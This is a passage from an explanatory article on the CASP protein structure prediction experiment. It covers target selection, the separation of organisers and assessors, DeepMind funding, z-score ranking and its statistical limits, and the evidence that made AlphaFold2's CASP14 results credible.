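The mix of targets also changes between rounds. X-ray crystallography supplied 58 of the 67 structures that remained in CASP13 but only about half of those in CASP16, where cryo-EM supplied nearly all the others. Cryo-EM is well suited to large molecules, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues identify size as the biggest cause of lower accuracy in recent predictions of single proteins. Kryshtafovych judged the CASP14 targets harder than those of earlier rounds, while the assessors of complexes in CASP16 thought their targets might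 be slightly easier than the previous round's. Changes in the average score may therefore come partly from changes in the targets.

The organisers also select targets. In CASP14, they gave priority to proteins with few similarities to known ones when choosing targets for human groups. CASP17 concentrated on problems that deep learning had not solved, so they told laboratories that a target was probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 could model it well. They acknowledge that this focus makes good targets harder to find. Tests that use the PDB's weekly releases avoid selection by the organisers, but not selection by the laboratories.

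All groups in a round predict the same targets, so these biases usually distort comparisons between groups less than they distort estimates of a method's general accuracy. The advice about AlphaFold 3 could distort both. If laboratories follow it, they will offer mainly targets on which AlphaFold 3 fails, and its score will understate its accuracy on ordinary proteins. A rival program that is no better overall but fails on different proteins will appear to beat it.

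## Who organises, who predicts and who judges?

CASP's organisers choose the targets, which already gives them some influence over the results. To avoid having more, they leave the judging to the assessors. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* explains that this keeps the organisers' biases out of the outcome.

### Separate jobs

John Moult, Krzysztof Fidelis, Andriy Kryshtafovych, Torsten Schwede and Maya Topf organised CASP17. Fidelis and Kryshtafovych work at the University of California, Davis, where CASP's data centre releases the targets, collects the predictions and calculates most of the scores. In CASP7 the centre gave every accepted prediction an accession number, so there was a record of which group had made each one.

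Each category has its own assessor or team of assessors. In CASP17, for example, Dawid Zyla of the University of Colorado judged complexes of antibodies and other immune molecules. Assessors may not predict in the category they judge, so they don't mark their own work. CASP also forbids participants to contact assessors directly, so they must send questions to a central address. Otherwise a group could lobby for a measure that suited its method, or reveal which entry was its own.

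Predictors meet at each conference and vote on major changes to the experiment. CASP depends on their goodwill, because it can show the state of the field only if most of the field takes part. Thirty-five groups took part in 1994 and 253 in 2006, and the 2026 round had 269 registrations, 74 of them servers. The organisers don't always get their way. They devoted a day of the CASP6 meeting to promising methods, and one predictor told them, "I don't come to CASP to listen to talks about things that don't work." Few people considered the day a success, so the organisers did not repeat it.

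CASP also limits how many times a laboratory can enter. Its *Registration Instructions* generally allow a predictor to belong to only one regular group and one server group. Without this limit, a laboratory could enter ten nearly identical versions of its method and have ten chances of a lucky first place, much like a developer who tests 20 variants on the same proteins. Laboratories can ask to register more groups if their methods really differ. Assessors and organisers later review the methods and can disqualify an extra group if they find no valid difference.

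Newcomers may not want to risk failing in public. For its 2018 round, CASP let groups apply to enter anonymously, on the condition that it would name the top performers. If an anonymous group published its CASP results, the organisers would take this as permission to identify it, so that readers could check the claim. A company could therefore stay silent about a bad result, but it could not advertise a good one and keep the rest of its record hidden.

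### What assessors know, and where the roles overlap

CASP's assessors eventually learn whose predictions they have judged, although *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* (2022) calls the competition double-blind. In CASP7 they learned who the teams were only after presenting their results to one another and to the organisers. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that CASP16's assessors worked from anonymised results on password-protected pages. Anonymity therefore protects the scoring and the first conclusions from bias, but not the published papers, which assessors finish once they know the names. It also protects less if one group is so far ahead that the assessors can guess who it is.

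People change roles between rounds. Neil Clarke submitted threading predictions in 1994 and judged the template-free category in 2006. Burkhard Rost, whose program PHD did well in 1996, was one of the organisers by 2006, and Schwede was an assessor in that round before he became an organiser. Former predictors are likely to know which errors matter. However, an assessor may expect to compete later, perhaps with one of today's competitors as the judge, and so could find it uncomfortable to give a harsh verdict. CASP's *Summary of prediction receiving status for servers at Prediction Center* for the 2026 round lists four servers whose names begin with "DASLAB". They appear to come from the laboratory of Rhiju Das, who led the assessment of RNA predictions in CASP15. The rules allow this because they bar assessors only from the parts of a round that they judge.

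Organisers and assessors also overlap within a round. Kryshtafovych and Anna Tramontano, both organisers of CASP7, co-wrote its assessment of methods that estimate a model's quality. Kryshtafovych also co-wrote the CASP16 assessments of single proteins, protein complexes and ligands. Janani Durairaj, who assessed ligands for CASP17 and helped to assess them in the two previous rounds, works at the University of Basel, as Schwede does. Schwede's group developed lDDT and much of the software that now calculates the scores. The assessors are therefore more clearly independent of the competitors than of the organisers. None of this suggests bad judging, and the people who know the data best are useful co-authors.

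It is less clear whether organisers or their laboratories may compete. Participation in CASP17 was "open to all", and the rules on its main page contain no ban on organisers like the one on assessors. After the first round, the organisers wrote in *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods* that it had been cathartic "for most of us predictors", which suggests that some of them had made predictions. An organiser who competes has an advantage, because some laboratories hand over their structures before the predictions are in. An explicit ban would help even if no organiser ever looked at these structures, because competitors would have less to take on trust.

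### How much is left to judgement

For its second round, in 1996, CASP planned to score predictions automatically as far as possible and let assessors add their own judgement where necessary. But Levitt, one of that round's assessors, concluded that "subjectivity is pervasive and affects us all". Ten years later, the organisers still did not think numerical scores were enough to draw final conclusions about a method.

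Assessors can add their own measures. In CASP7 Randy Read, who judged the most accurate models, tested their practical value by checking whether they would work in molecular replacement, a technique in which crystallographers use an approximate structure to help interpret their X-ray data. In the same round, assessors changed the measure for predicted contacts, the pairs of residues that touch in the folded protein. The organisers acknowledged that the change affected how useful the methods appeared, although the predictions were the same.

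How assessors divide a protein into evaluation units can even reverse a result. Suppose a protein has two halves of equal size. Group A models each half well enough for a GDT_TS of 90 but gets the angle between them badly wrong. Group B gets the angle right but reaches only 70 on each half. If the assessors score the whole protein, B wins by about 70 to 45, because A's model can match only one half at a time. If they split it, A wins by 90 to 70. Splitting makes sense if the angle varies in nature or is an accident of how the molecules packed in the crystal, but not if the protein's function depends on that angle. In CASP7, 95 targets became 123 separately scored domains.

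Some assessors also ranked models by eye. For CASP7 targets without templates, they used GDT_TS to draw up a shortlist and then inspected the models to decide the final order. They could compare the models with the measured structures but still had to decide which errors mattered most, and experts can disagree about that. Clarke's team compared the visual and GDT_TS rankings to see where they differed and how long the shortlist needed to be.

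Assessors may also reject a target altogether. They cancelled three in CASP7 because the experimental structures were of poor quality. Cancelling a target can help or hurt particular groups, so it is safer if the assessors do not know whose predictions they are discarding.

Predictors cannot tune their entries to a measure that an assessor adds after the deadline. But an assessor who has already seen the results may, without meaning to, choose a measure that favours one kind of method, and hiding the names does not prevent this. CASP addresses this by keeping the old measures alongside the new ones. CASP17's assessors were to start from criteria developed in earlier rounds and, where possible, also apply the previous round's criteria, so that readers could see the effect of any change. Before CASP16, the organisers and assessors together reviewed the measures and reduced more than 30 evaluation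 tools to 20. They dropped those that were too coarse for current models or that assessors had rarely used in the previous three rounds.

Predictors have sometimes helped to write the criteria. In 1996 the organisers invited comments on draft criteria for two weeks and released the first targets about a week later. For the 1998 round, CASP revised its threading criteria with a group of experienced threading predictors. They knew the weaknesses of the old criteria better than anyone, but their own methods would be judged by the new ones. It helped that they had to settle the criteria before they could know which would suit them best on that year's targets.

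### How outsiders can check the verdict

CASP publishes the predictions, the numerical results and the reference structures that laboratories have released. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that they downloaded the CASP16 scoring software for free or got it from its developers on request. A researcher who dislikes an assessor's choice of measure can therefore rescore every model with another, or divide the proteins differently. Old predictions also remain usable. In 2019 CASP recalculated results from its early rounds with updated programs.

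CAPRI, the Critical Assessment of PRedicted Interactions, provides a second official assessment for protein complexes. It is a separate blind test that runs joint rounds with CASP. Groups that submit to CAPRI's server can have their five best models forwarded to CASP automatically, and each experiment evaluates the predictions by its own rules. CAPRI has used the same criteria since it began and concentrates on the surfaces where molecules meet, while CASP's measures can change with its assessors. A group that does well in both is therefore unlikely to owe its success to a convenient choice of measure.

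The two assessments still share reference structures, so an error in a structure would affect both. Neither a second assessment nor public data can show whether someone saw an answer early, because a leaked structure would look like an excellent prediction on any sensible measure. To prevent leaks, CASP relies on the discretion of the laboratories and the security of the data centre.

### Who pays for CASP?

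A grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund CASP's operations in 2020, when AlphaFold2 took part. The same grant provided $638,990 in the 2024 fiscal year, and NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024) lists 31 May 2025 as the project's end date. The medical news site STAT reported that CASP's federal funding lapsed in 2025 and that Google DeepMind gave it a one-time gift. During the 2026 round, CASP's website still named the NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences as its sponsor, but this does not show whether the grant had been renewed.

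CASP accepted a financial gift from Google DeepMind, whose work it had judged and might judge again. John Jumper sits on CASP17's scientific advisory board, and the board's page lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind. He and the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing AlphaFold2.

A donor could benefit without changing any scores. Organisers who hope for another gift might hesitate to add a category in which the donor's program is likely to fail, or might pay more attention to the donor's views on what to test next. They might do this without being asked or noticing it. An advisory board is also a natural place to discuss such choices. Even if nobody is influenced, a company's success in CASP is less convincing to outsiders if the company helps fund the competition.

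The main reply is that a sponsor has little control over what determines a score. Outside laboratories measure the structures, predictors submit their predictions before those structures are public, and anyone can recalculate the results afterwards. The gift also came too late to affect the 2020 result. It was a single payment, so Google DeepMind could not threaten to withdraw regular funding, although the organisers might still hope for another gift.

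The advisory board does not appear to be controlled by one company either. Jumper has one of seven seats, and three others belong to David Baker, Minkyung Baek and David Jones, who have developed prediction methods outside Google DeepMind. CASP17 also steered laboratories away from targets that AlphaFold 3 could model well, which a sponsor seeking flattering results would be unlikely to request. Google DeepMind's stake may also be shrinking, since Scientific American reported in August 2026 that the company had broken up the AlphaFold team. However, it still has a reputation to protect, which comes partly from CASP.

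Companies with an interest in the results have supported CASP since it began. Two software firms, MSI and Biosym, helped to pay for the 1994 meeting, and predictors used modelling packages from both in that round. Biosym's own staff also took part, and CASP's *Meeting on Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (1994) includes their account of modelling a bacterial protein with the company's software. The organisers still reported that plenty had gone wrong with the predictions. But government bodies also sponsored that meeting, and a company's gift matters more when public funding has lapsed.

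The reply is therefore stronger for the scores than for the choice of what to test. If the organisers dropped a category to please a donor, the public data would not show it, because there would be no predictions to rescore.

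## How are predictions ranked, and how reliable is the ranking?

CASP's assessors usually rank groups by converting their thousands of scores into z-scores, which express how far each score is above or below the average for its target, in standard deviations. They do this instead of averaging each group's raw GDT_TS over all the targets because targets differ greatly in difficulty, so the same lead can mean different things. Five points is a small lead on a target where groups score anywhere from 20 to 80, but a large one where nearly all of them score between 60 and 65.

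### From scores to a ranking

A forum post by kfidelis (2018), in *Discussion*, evidently the organiser Krzysztof Fidelis, describes the usual procedure. With small variations, assessors do the following:

1. Score every group's prediction for a target, for example with GDT_TS.
2. Convert each score x into a z-score, z = (x − μ) / σ, where μ is the average score on that target and σ the standard deviation.
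3. Drop predictions with a z-score below −2 and recalculate μ, σ and the z-scores without them.
4. Raise any z-score below a chosen floor, either −2 or 0, to that floor.
5. Add up each group's z-scores over all targets, usually counting a missing prediction as if it had scored the floor.

The third step keeps one group's failed prediction from distorting the other groups' z-scores. Suppose seven groups score 50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60 and 62, and a bug in an eighth group's program produces a structure that scores 8. The average is 50 and the standard deviation is 16.3. The group at 62 then has a z-score of only 0.74, and the group at 50 counts as average although it did worse than every other working program. The broken structure has a z-score of −2.6, so the assessors drop it. The average rises to 56, the standard deviation falls to 4, and the z-scores of the groups at 62 and 50 become 1.5 and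 −1.5.

The floor protects the group that had the accident. On the recalculated scale, the broken structure is 12 standard deviations below average, which without a floor would cancel out good results on many other targets. Fidelis gives the milder example of a method with a z-score of 1 on four targets and −4 on a fifth. Without a floor, it averages 0 and looks ordinary. It averages 0.4 with a floor of −2 and 0.8 with a floor of 0. Assessors have generally wanted to avoid discouraging risky methods, but a floor of 0 scores a hopeless prediction the same as an average one, so a group can gamble without penalty.

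### What z-scores hide

Suppose five groups score 50, 52, 54, 56 and 92 on a target. The average is 60.8 and the standard deviation is 15.73, so the top group's z-score is (92 − 60.8) / 15.73 = 1.98.

| GDT_TS | z-score, all five groups | z-score without the top group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.69 | −1.34 |
| 52 | −0.56 | −0.45 |
| 54 | −0.43 | 0.45 |
| 56 | −0.31 | 1.34 |
| 92 | 1.98 | – |

With n groups, no z-score calculated this way can exceed √(n − 1), which is 2 for five groups. The top group is already so close to this limit that a perfect score of 100 would raise its z-score only to 1.99. A score of 70 would have given it a z-score of 1.92. The z-score therefore shows that this group was far ahead of the others but gives little indication of how far.

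The exceptional score also affects the other groups. The group at 56 beat three of its four rivals but still gets a negative z-score. With a floor of 0, the lower four groups all get a z-score of 0, so this target does not help to separate them. The third step does not prevent this, because it removes only exceptionally bad predictions. In a real round the effect is smaller because there are more groups. If 99 groups have a standard deviation of 10 points and one more group scores 50 points above their average, the differences between the 99 groups' z-scores shrink by about a tenth.

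*Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category* describes z-scores that depend less on extreme values. The assessors used the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. In the example, the median is 54 and the median distance from it is 2, so the group at 56 would be one unit above the median and the group at 92 would be 19 units above. But this single target could then outweigh a dozen others in the top group's total score.

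No version of the z-score shows absolute accuracy. Five groups that score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 get the same z-scores as five that score 88, 89, 90, 91 and 92, even though the best model in the first set is rough and every model in the second is excellent. Fidelis warns that z-scores can make a prediction look too good when few groups produced anything useful for the target.

For the same reason, z-scores can't show whether the field has improved since the last round. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared single-protein predictions from CASP15 and CASP16 using GDT_HA, a version of GDT_TS with cutoffs half as large. The best group's average rose from 71.6 to 77.4. But ColabFold, a public program based on AlphaFold2, had changed little between the rounds, and its average rose even more, from 64.7 to 72.2. This suggests that the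 targets had become easier. When the assessors matched targets of similar difficulty, the best predictions averaged 80.8 in CASP15 and 81.0 in CASP16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Reading the CASP14 table

CASP's *TS Analysis* ranks 146 groups in the 2020 round by their GDT_TS z-scores on 92 evaluation units. AlphaFold2's total is 244.0. The second group, BAKER, from David Baker's laboratory, totals 90.8 if scores below −2 are raised to −2, and 92.1 if all negative scores are raised to 0. The totals differ because BAKER did slightly worse than average on some units, where its negative scores add up to −1.3. Both figures are in circulation, and *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives the lower one. AlphaFold2's total is the same under either rule, so it was not below average on any of the 92 units.

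AlphaFold2's average z-score was 2.65 and BAKER's was 0.99. Zero on this scale is the performance of an average group, so these scores don't mean that AlphaFold2 was 2.7 times as accurate. If 50 weak groups had not entered, the average performance would have been higher and both z-scores would have changed, even though the predictions were the same. AlphaFold2's raw scores, which had a median of 92.4, show that it was accurate and not just better than its rivals.

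AlphaFold2's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. In *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets*, Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021) assessed 38 units without close templates, and AlphaFold2 beat every other group on 36 of them. If it had only an even chance of beating the best rival prediction on each unit, the probability of winning 36 or more would be about three in a billion. Some of the units were related, so they were not 38 independent trials, but even 18 or more wins in 19 independent trials would have a probability of less than one in 25,000.

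### Choices that change the order

Further down the table, the ranking depends much more on the assessors' choices. FEIG-R3, another entry in CASP14, is twentieth with a floor of −2 and twelfth with a floor of 0. Assessors in the same round can choose different floors. In CASP16, Yuan and colleagues preferred −2 because it separated groups better and rewarded consistency at a time when most predictions were good. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, which covers estimates of the predictions' accuracy, reports a floor of 0.

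Assessors can average the z-scores instead of summing them. The two methods give the same order if every group predicts every target, but many groups don't. In CASP14, FOLDYNE submitted a prediction for only one evaluation unit and got a respectable z-score of 0.73. With a floor of −2, it ranks sixth by average but 144th by sum, because it loses 2 points for each of the 91 units it skipped. Neither rank is much evidence of how good its method is. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* avoided such cases by leaving out groups that had predicted fewer than 60% of the targets.

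Even the strongest groups can lose points for missing predictions. For the part of CASP14 that tested how the domains of a protein fit together, CASP lists AlphaFold2 with 35.3 points under one floor and 33.3 under the other. The two-point difference equals the penalty for one missing prediction. AlphaFold2 predicted ten targets, and the second-place group predicted eleven.

A group may submit up to five structures for each target, numbered so that model 1 is the one it trusts most. *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement* points out that ranking groups by model 1 tests whether they can recognise their best work. This is closer to what a biologist needs, since a biologist has no measured structure to compare the five candidates with. Ranking groups by the best of the five gives credit for a correct structure even if the group did not know which one it was. The assessors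 of RNA and DNA were even more lenient. They took the best result on each measure separately, so one group's scores for a target could come from different structures. Their reasons were that the molecule may adopt more than one shape and that accuracy in this field is still modest.

The choice of measure tends to matter less. Kinch and colleagues based their official ranking on GDT_TS, a score for the arrangement of helices and strands, with a small contribution from MolProbity, a check for physically implausible geometry. They then tried 25 other schemes, some with a different formula or set of targets and some with a single measure. The same seven groups took the top seven places in 20 of them, usually with at most a few adjacent groups swapping ranks. Under one measure of contact areas, two other entries ranked fifth and sixth, but their average scores were barely better than those of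 the groups they displaced.

Yuan and colleagues combined nine measures for CASP16 and found that removing any one of them left the top groups largely unchanged. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because most of the nine are highly correlated and reward the same qualities. MolProbity, which doesn't depend on similarity to the reference, was the exception. Giving it more weight changed the order substantially, and some of the leading groups scored poorly on it. The assessors kept its weight at one sixteenth to keep it from dominating the ranking. A user who cares about realistic geometry might reasonably prefer a different winner.

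Each evaluation unit normally adds its own z-score to the total, so a protein that the assessors divide into four units counts four times as much as one they leave whole. Yuan and colleagues corrected for this by giving each unit a weight of 1/N, where N is the number of units from the same target. One reason was that the two CASP16 targets with the most units also had similar structures.

### How many targets does it take?

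A group can finish first through luck, particularly when there are few targets. Marti-Renom, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2002), in *Reliability of Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction Methods*, examined this for the fourth round of CASP, which had only 14 targets for comparative modelling. They compared methods in pairs, using only targets that both methods had predicted. For each shared target, they subtracted one method's score from the other's. If the n differences have an average D and a standard deviation S, the true average difference probably lies within

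D ± t × S / √n

where t is a number slightly above 2 for samples of this size and 95% confidence. If this range includes zero, the test can't tell the two methods apart. Statisticians call this a paired t-test. Pairing helps because a hard target lowers both scores and so largely cancels out in the difference.

The top eight methods differed by only 1.3 points on average, on a scale much like that of GDT_TS. The differences had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and a typical pair of methods shared about 13 targets. The range for the difference is therefore −1.5 to 4.1 points, so the apparently weaker method could easily have been the better one. With these averages, separating two methods would take about 50 shared targets. Marti-Renom and colleagues calculated the number for each pair and found that, on average, a pair needed 47 more shared targets than it had.

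A published review of that round had named one team as the continuing leader in comparative modelling, but that team's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of 53 other methods that had predicted more than ten targets. The t-test assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, so Marti-Renom and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not make this assumption, and reached the same conclusions.

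Fourteen targets were still enough to detect a large difference. The researchers added a hypothetical method that copied the closest known structure and matched its residues perfectly to those of the target. It beat the top eight methods by 12.3 points on average, and the test easily separated it from all of them. A small blind test can thus identify a breakthrough even if it cannot determine which method came second.

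Recent assessors often use bootstrap resampling instead. For two groups with 40 targets in common, a computer draws 40 targets at random from the list, with repeats allowed, and checks which group has the higher total. It does this 1,000 times. If one group wins at least 95% of the draws, the assessors treat its lead as significant. The method exposes leads that depend on a single target. Suppose group A is 3 points ahead of group B overall because it gained 4 points on one target and lost 1 point over the other 39. About 36% of the draws will leave out that target, and B will usually win those.

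Both kinds of test assume that the targets are independent, which they often aren't. In CASP14, nine targets were pieces of a single RNA polymerase, an enzyme 2,180 residues long. The AlphaFold2 team first predicted the pieces separately, then noticed that searching with the whole sequence found many more related proteins for four of them. Drawing on the whole chain raised the average GDT_TS for the nine from 67.4 to 85.4. One good idea improved several scores at once, and a test that counts them as separate successes will overstate the certainty of its result. The 1/N weighting would not have corrected this, because the pieces were separate targets.

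Assessors also compare many pairs of groups. Twenty groups form 190 pairs, so even if all twenty were equally good, tests at the 5% level would be expected to find nine or ten "significant" differences. The CASP10 refinement assessors used a stricter 1% level but did not correct for the number of comparisons.

### When most entries share the same core

CASP16's ranking of protein complex predictions shows how hard it has become to separate the leading groups. Zhang and colleagues ranked 87 groups on 40 complexes. Their first ranking used each group's best structure from the stage in which the organisers supplied the number of copies of each chain. Four of the top five entries belonged to the MULTICOM series, from Jianlin Cheng's laboratory, and the other was Kiharalab. The top entry, MULTICOM_AI, was significantly better in bootstrap comparisons than every group outside its own series except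 Kiharalab and kozakovvajda. Kiharalab was not significantly better than many of the groups below it. The assessors concluded that there was no single winner.

The top 20 groups did not differ significantly when judged only on their first models, the ones they had ranked best of the five they submitted. The leaders had been better at producing a good structure among the five, but not at choosing it. A group that picked at random would put its best structure first 20% of the time. Most of the top groups did so for less than 40% of the complexes, and only PEZYFoldings, at 58%, did much better.

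The assessors combined all three stages of the competition for the main ranking. Kiharalab moved ahead of MULTICOM_AI when the assessors counted the best structures but dropped when they counted first models, probably because its first models often had the wrong number of chains when the organisers withheld that number. The combined ranking separated the leaders from most other groups more clearly than the individual stages did. But the stages largely reused the same 40 complexes, so if the resampling treated each appearance as a new target, it made the differences look more certain than they were.

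Most of the leading groups had built their methods around AlphaFold 3 or AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold2 for complexes. Similar methods tend to succeed and fail on the same targets, which makes a paired test more sensitive. Suppose two groups' scores each have a standard deviation of 20 points across targets. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, one group needs an average lead of about 6.4 points over 40 targets to be significantly better, but at a correlation of 0.95, a lead of 2 points is enough. However, groups that start from the same program may differ by less than 2 points.

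A significant lead also doesn't show that one group has the better method, because groups have unequal computing resources and those also affect the ranking. The AlphaFold 3 entry, which Arne Elofsson's laboratory submitted through the public server, was drawn from five structures per target, while some competitors generated thousands. Zhang and colleagues worry that CASP is becoming a competition of scale, where groups win by running the same programs more often.

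The results for single proteins show that the additional work sometimes gains little. Three entries from Jianyi Yang's laboratory led the main ranking, which used best structures, by a statistically significant margin. When Yuan and colleagues ranked first models instead, using only the main stage, Yang's laboratory stayed on top, but the AlphaFold 3 server rose to second place and was not significantly worse than the winner. There may have been too few targets to detect a modest difference between the two.

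The clearest winner in CASP16's complexes was kozakovvajda, a group whose method differed from the others'. For the eight targets that paired an antibody or a smaller relative of one with the molecule it binds, the group generated billions of possible arrangements by fitting the two shapes together, and used AlphaFold mainly to model the separate parts and to refine and select the results. Its first models were significantly better than those of the other groups, most of which could not be reliably distinguished from one another. Zhang and colleagues also ran AlphaFold 3 themselves, generating 5,000 structures for each target, but its results were still well behind kozakovvajda's. Even so, they considered eight targets too few to establish that kozakovvajda's method was a breakthrough.

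## Why did CASP14 make AlphaFold2's accuracy credible?

Scientists believed that AlphaFold2 was accurate mainly because DeepMind controlled little in CASP14 except its own entry. Outside laboratories supplied the answers, and independent assessors judged the predictions. Many scientists were convinced before they knew how AlphaFold2 worked. DeepMind's conference talk in December 2020 gave few details, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues acknowledge that it fell short of what CASP expects. DeepMind did not publish the full method until July 2021, but by May of that year Lupas and colleagues, who had assessed part of the round, were already describing a consensus that the prediction problem was solved for single protein chains.

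### How large the improvement was

The improvement was greatest on the hardest targets, those with no detectable template. The best median GDT_TS on these was about 40 in CASP12 (2016), according to Bouatta and colleagues. A prediction with that score probably has the wrong overall shape. The first version of AlphaFold raised the median to 58.9 in CASP13 (2018), and AlphaFold2 raised it to 87 in CASP14. Over all targets, the median was 68.5 for the first AlphaFold and 92.4 for AlphaFold2.

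The first AlphaFold won CASP13 but made the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. In CASP14, another group got a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold2 on only four targets. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who develops prediction methods, had expected slower progress. After CASP13, he forecast a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022 and did not expect scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020) writes that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance.

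AlphaFold2 had few bad failures, which a high median alone could not show. Jumper and colleagues report that its best prediction scored above 90 for 58 of 92 domains and above 70 for 87. Of the other five, two had reference structures from NMR that were themselves open to question, and three were parts of larger complexes. One of those three, from a bacterial flagellum, scored about 50. In the real structure, neighbouring copies of this protein change one another's shape, but the organisers had not told predictors how the copies fit together.

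### What AlphaFold2 takes in and produces

AlphaFold2 is a neural network that DeepMind trained on structures from the PDB. It takes a protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and any available templates. Earlier methods, including the first AlphaFold, usually reduced the alignment to statistics about which residues vary together. They used these to predict distances between residues, and a separate procedure then looked for a structure that fitted the distances. AlphaFold2 works on the alignment itself and directly produces the coordinates of the atoms. It feeds its results back into the network several times to improve them.

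AlphaFold2 also produces a pLDDT score for each residue, which estimates how accurate that part of the structure is. DeepMind used five trained versions of the network to make five predictions for each target and normally submitted them in order of pLDDT.

### The argument for believing the scores

Nobody could have established AlphaFold2's accuracy without comparing its predictions to measured structures. Earlier in 2020, CASP participants had predicted the structures of ten coronavirus proteins before any laboratory had determined them, and a range of programs estimated which predictions were the most accurate, but the programs agreed very little. When laboratories later determined two of the structures, the models from DeepMind's group were by far the best, but only one program had picked one of them as best, and only for one protein.

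CASP14's reference structures were not public, so DeepMind could not have trained or tuned the network on them. This rules out the main reason to distrust a retrospective test. AlphaFold2 could still have done well by copying the known structures of related proteins, but its results on targets without detectable relatives make that unlikely. The best predictions for these targets, nearly all from AlphaFold2, scored above 90 in about 30% of cases and at least 80 in 75%.

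Groups also had to submit their predictions before they could see the structures. Otherwise, DeepMind could have generated hundreds of structures for each protein and reported whichever came closest. CASP did allow five attempts per target, but AlphaFold2 gained little from this. Its best attempts averaged 88.8, compared with 87.3 across all five.

Outsiders did the scoring, so DeepMind could not choose a flattering measure or leave out its failures. The assessors knew AlphaFold2 only as group 427, though Lupas says in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that he and most other people had guessed who it was. This matters less because the result depended on a calculation that anyone can repeat rather than on the assessors' opinions.

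The organisers rated the CASP14 targets as harder than those of the previous few rounds, which counts against AlQuraishi's initial worry that AlphaFold2 scored highly because the targets were easy. The other groups had to predict the same targets, and on some of them the next-best method scored about 20, no better than a random structure, while AlphaFold2 scored almost 90. Easier targets would have raised everyone's scores, so they could not explain this gap.

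Finally, the targets came from 39 laboratory groups in 15 countries. A leak from one laboratory might have given AlphaFold2 a few high scores, but not 58 scores above 90. However, a breach at CASP's data centre could have exposed many answers at once, and no one could have detected it from the scores. The variety of sources also makes it unlikely that AlphaFold2 was good at only one family of proteins that was common in the test.

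### Did anyone suspect DeepMind of cheating?

Press reports said that the organisers had worried about cheating. According to a first-hand account by Lupas and colleagues, the assessor Nick Grishin said of group 427 at an online meeting of organisers and assessors in August 2020 that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas's group responded by offering a protein whose structure nobody knew, so the answer could not be copied.

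The protein was Af1503, a membrane receptor from an archaeon, a type of single-celled organism. The laboratory had tried for almost a decade to determine its structure from X-ray data. An X-ray experiment records the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, which is how far its waves are shifted relative to the other beams' waves. Crystallographers need both to calculate where the atoms are. In molecular replacement, they fit a similar structure into the crystal and calculate approximate phases from it. They combine these phases with the measured strengths to make a map of the molecule. If the starting structure is close enough to the real one, the map also shows parts that were missing or wrong in the starting structure.

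Af1503 became target T1100. Marcus Hartmann, who worked on the structure with Lupas, first failed with a complete AlphaFold2 model, which did not quite fit because AlphaFold2 had predicted a single chain and the real protein is a pair of chains. He then used only one domain and a short stretch next to it, and the rest of the protein became clearly visible in the map. Lupas said that the model gave them the structure in half an hour. The model had a GDT_TS of about 80, and the next-best group's model scored about 55.

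A single success could not prove that DeepMind had predicted every other target honestly, but it showed that AlphaFold2 could produce an accurate structure when there was no answer to leak. That made cheating a much less plausible explanation for the other scores. The success is weaker evidence that only AlphaFold2 could have done this. Lupas and colleagues considered the other groups' models poor starting points, but *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* (McCoy, Sammito and Read, 2022) reports that several of the submitted models worked.

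### Other structures that the predictions helped to solve

Af1503 was one of seven targets for which laboratories had collected data but could not determine the structure. The organisers sent AlphaFold2's models to those laboratories. Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues (2021) report in *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-EM structure determination* that the laboratories then solved four of the seven structures. Poor data seem to have prevented them from solving the other three.

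One of the four was FoxB, a membrane protein that helps a bacterium take up iron. Henning Tidow's laboratory in Hamburg had built 60 to 70% of its backbone but had then been stuck for a year. The group tried more than 30 models from CASP servers, many of which had the right overall fold, but only AlphaFold2's worked. Its alpha carbons were typically within 1 Å of their positions in the final structure. The laboratory also found a better crystal and combined the model with other measurements, so AlphaFold2 was only partly responsible for the solution.

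Another was an enzyme that a virus uses to copy its genes. Petr Leiman's group in Texas had spent years working on it with cryo-EM and crystallography and had built about 90% of the structure by hand. The models made the rest easy to finish. One of the enzyme's five proteins had no known relative in GenBank, a public database of gene sequences. AlphaFold2 predicted both of that protein's domains well but got the angle between them wrong. The fourth structure, a bacterial enzyme called Sia24, is weaker evidence because the researchers thought they would probably have solved it eventually without AlphaFold2.

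Molecular replacement can mislead because phases calculated from a wrong model tend to produce a map that resembles that model. The best evidence therefore comes from features that appeared in the maps but were missing from the models. The FoxB map showed two haem groups, which are iron-containing molecules that AlphaFold2 had not been asked to predict. Separate measurements confirmed where the iron was. Leiman's group tried the models on a second set of crystal data and eventually saw the piece of DNA that the group had crystallised with the enzyme.

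AlphaFold2 also exposed a mistake in a finished structure. Osnat Herzberg's group in Maryland had determined part of a virus's tail but could not explain a strong signal in one region of the map. AlphaFold2's model had a different arrangement around two residues there. When the researchers adopted it, they had to shift 20 residues along the chain, and the unexplained signal disappeared.

These cases came from laboratories that needed help, so they can't show how often the method works. McCoy and colleagues therefore tried AlphaFold2's models on 34 crystal structures from CASP14. Laboratories had already solved most of these structures without the models. The models were good enough to solve 31 and partly solve two more. The one failure was a simple bundle of helices, a kind of structure known to be difficult for molecular replacement.

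### How much did DeepMind's staff contribute?

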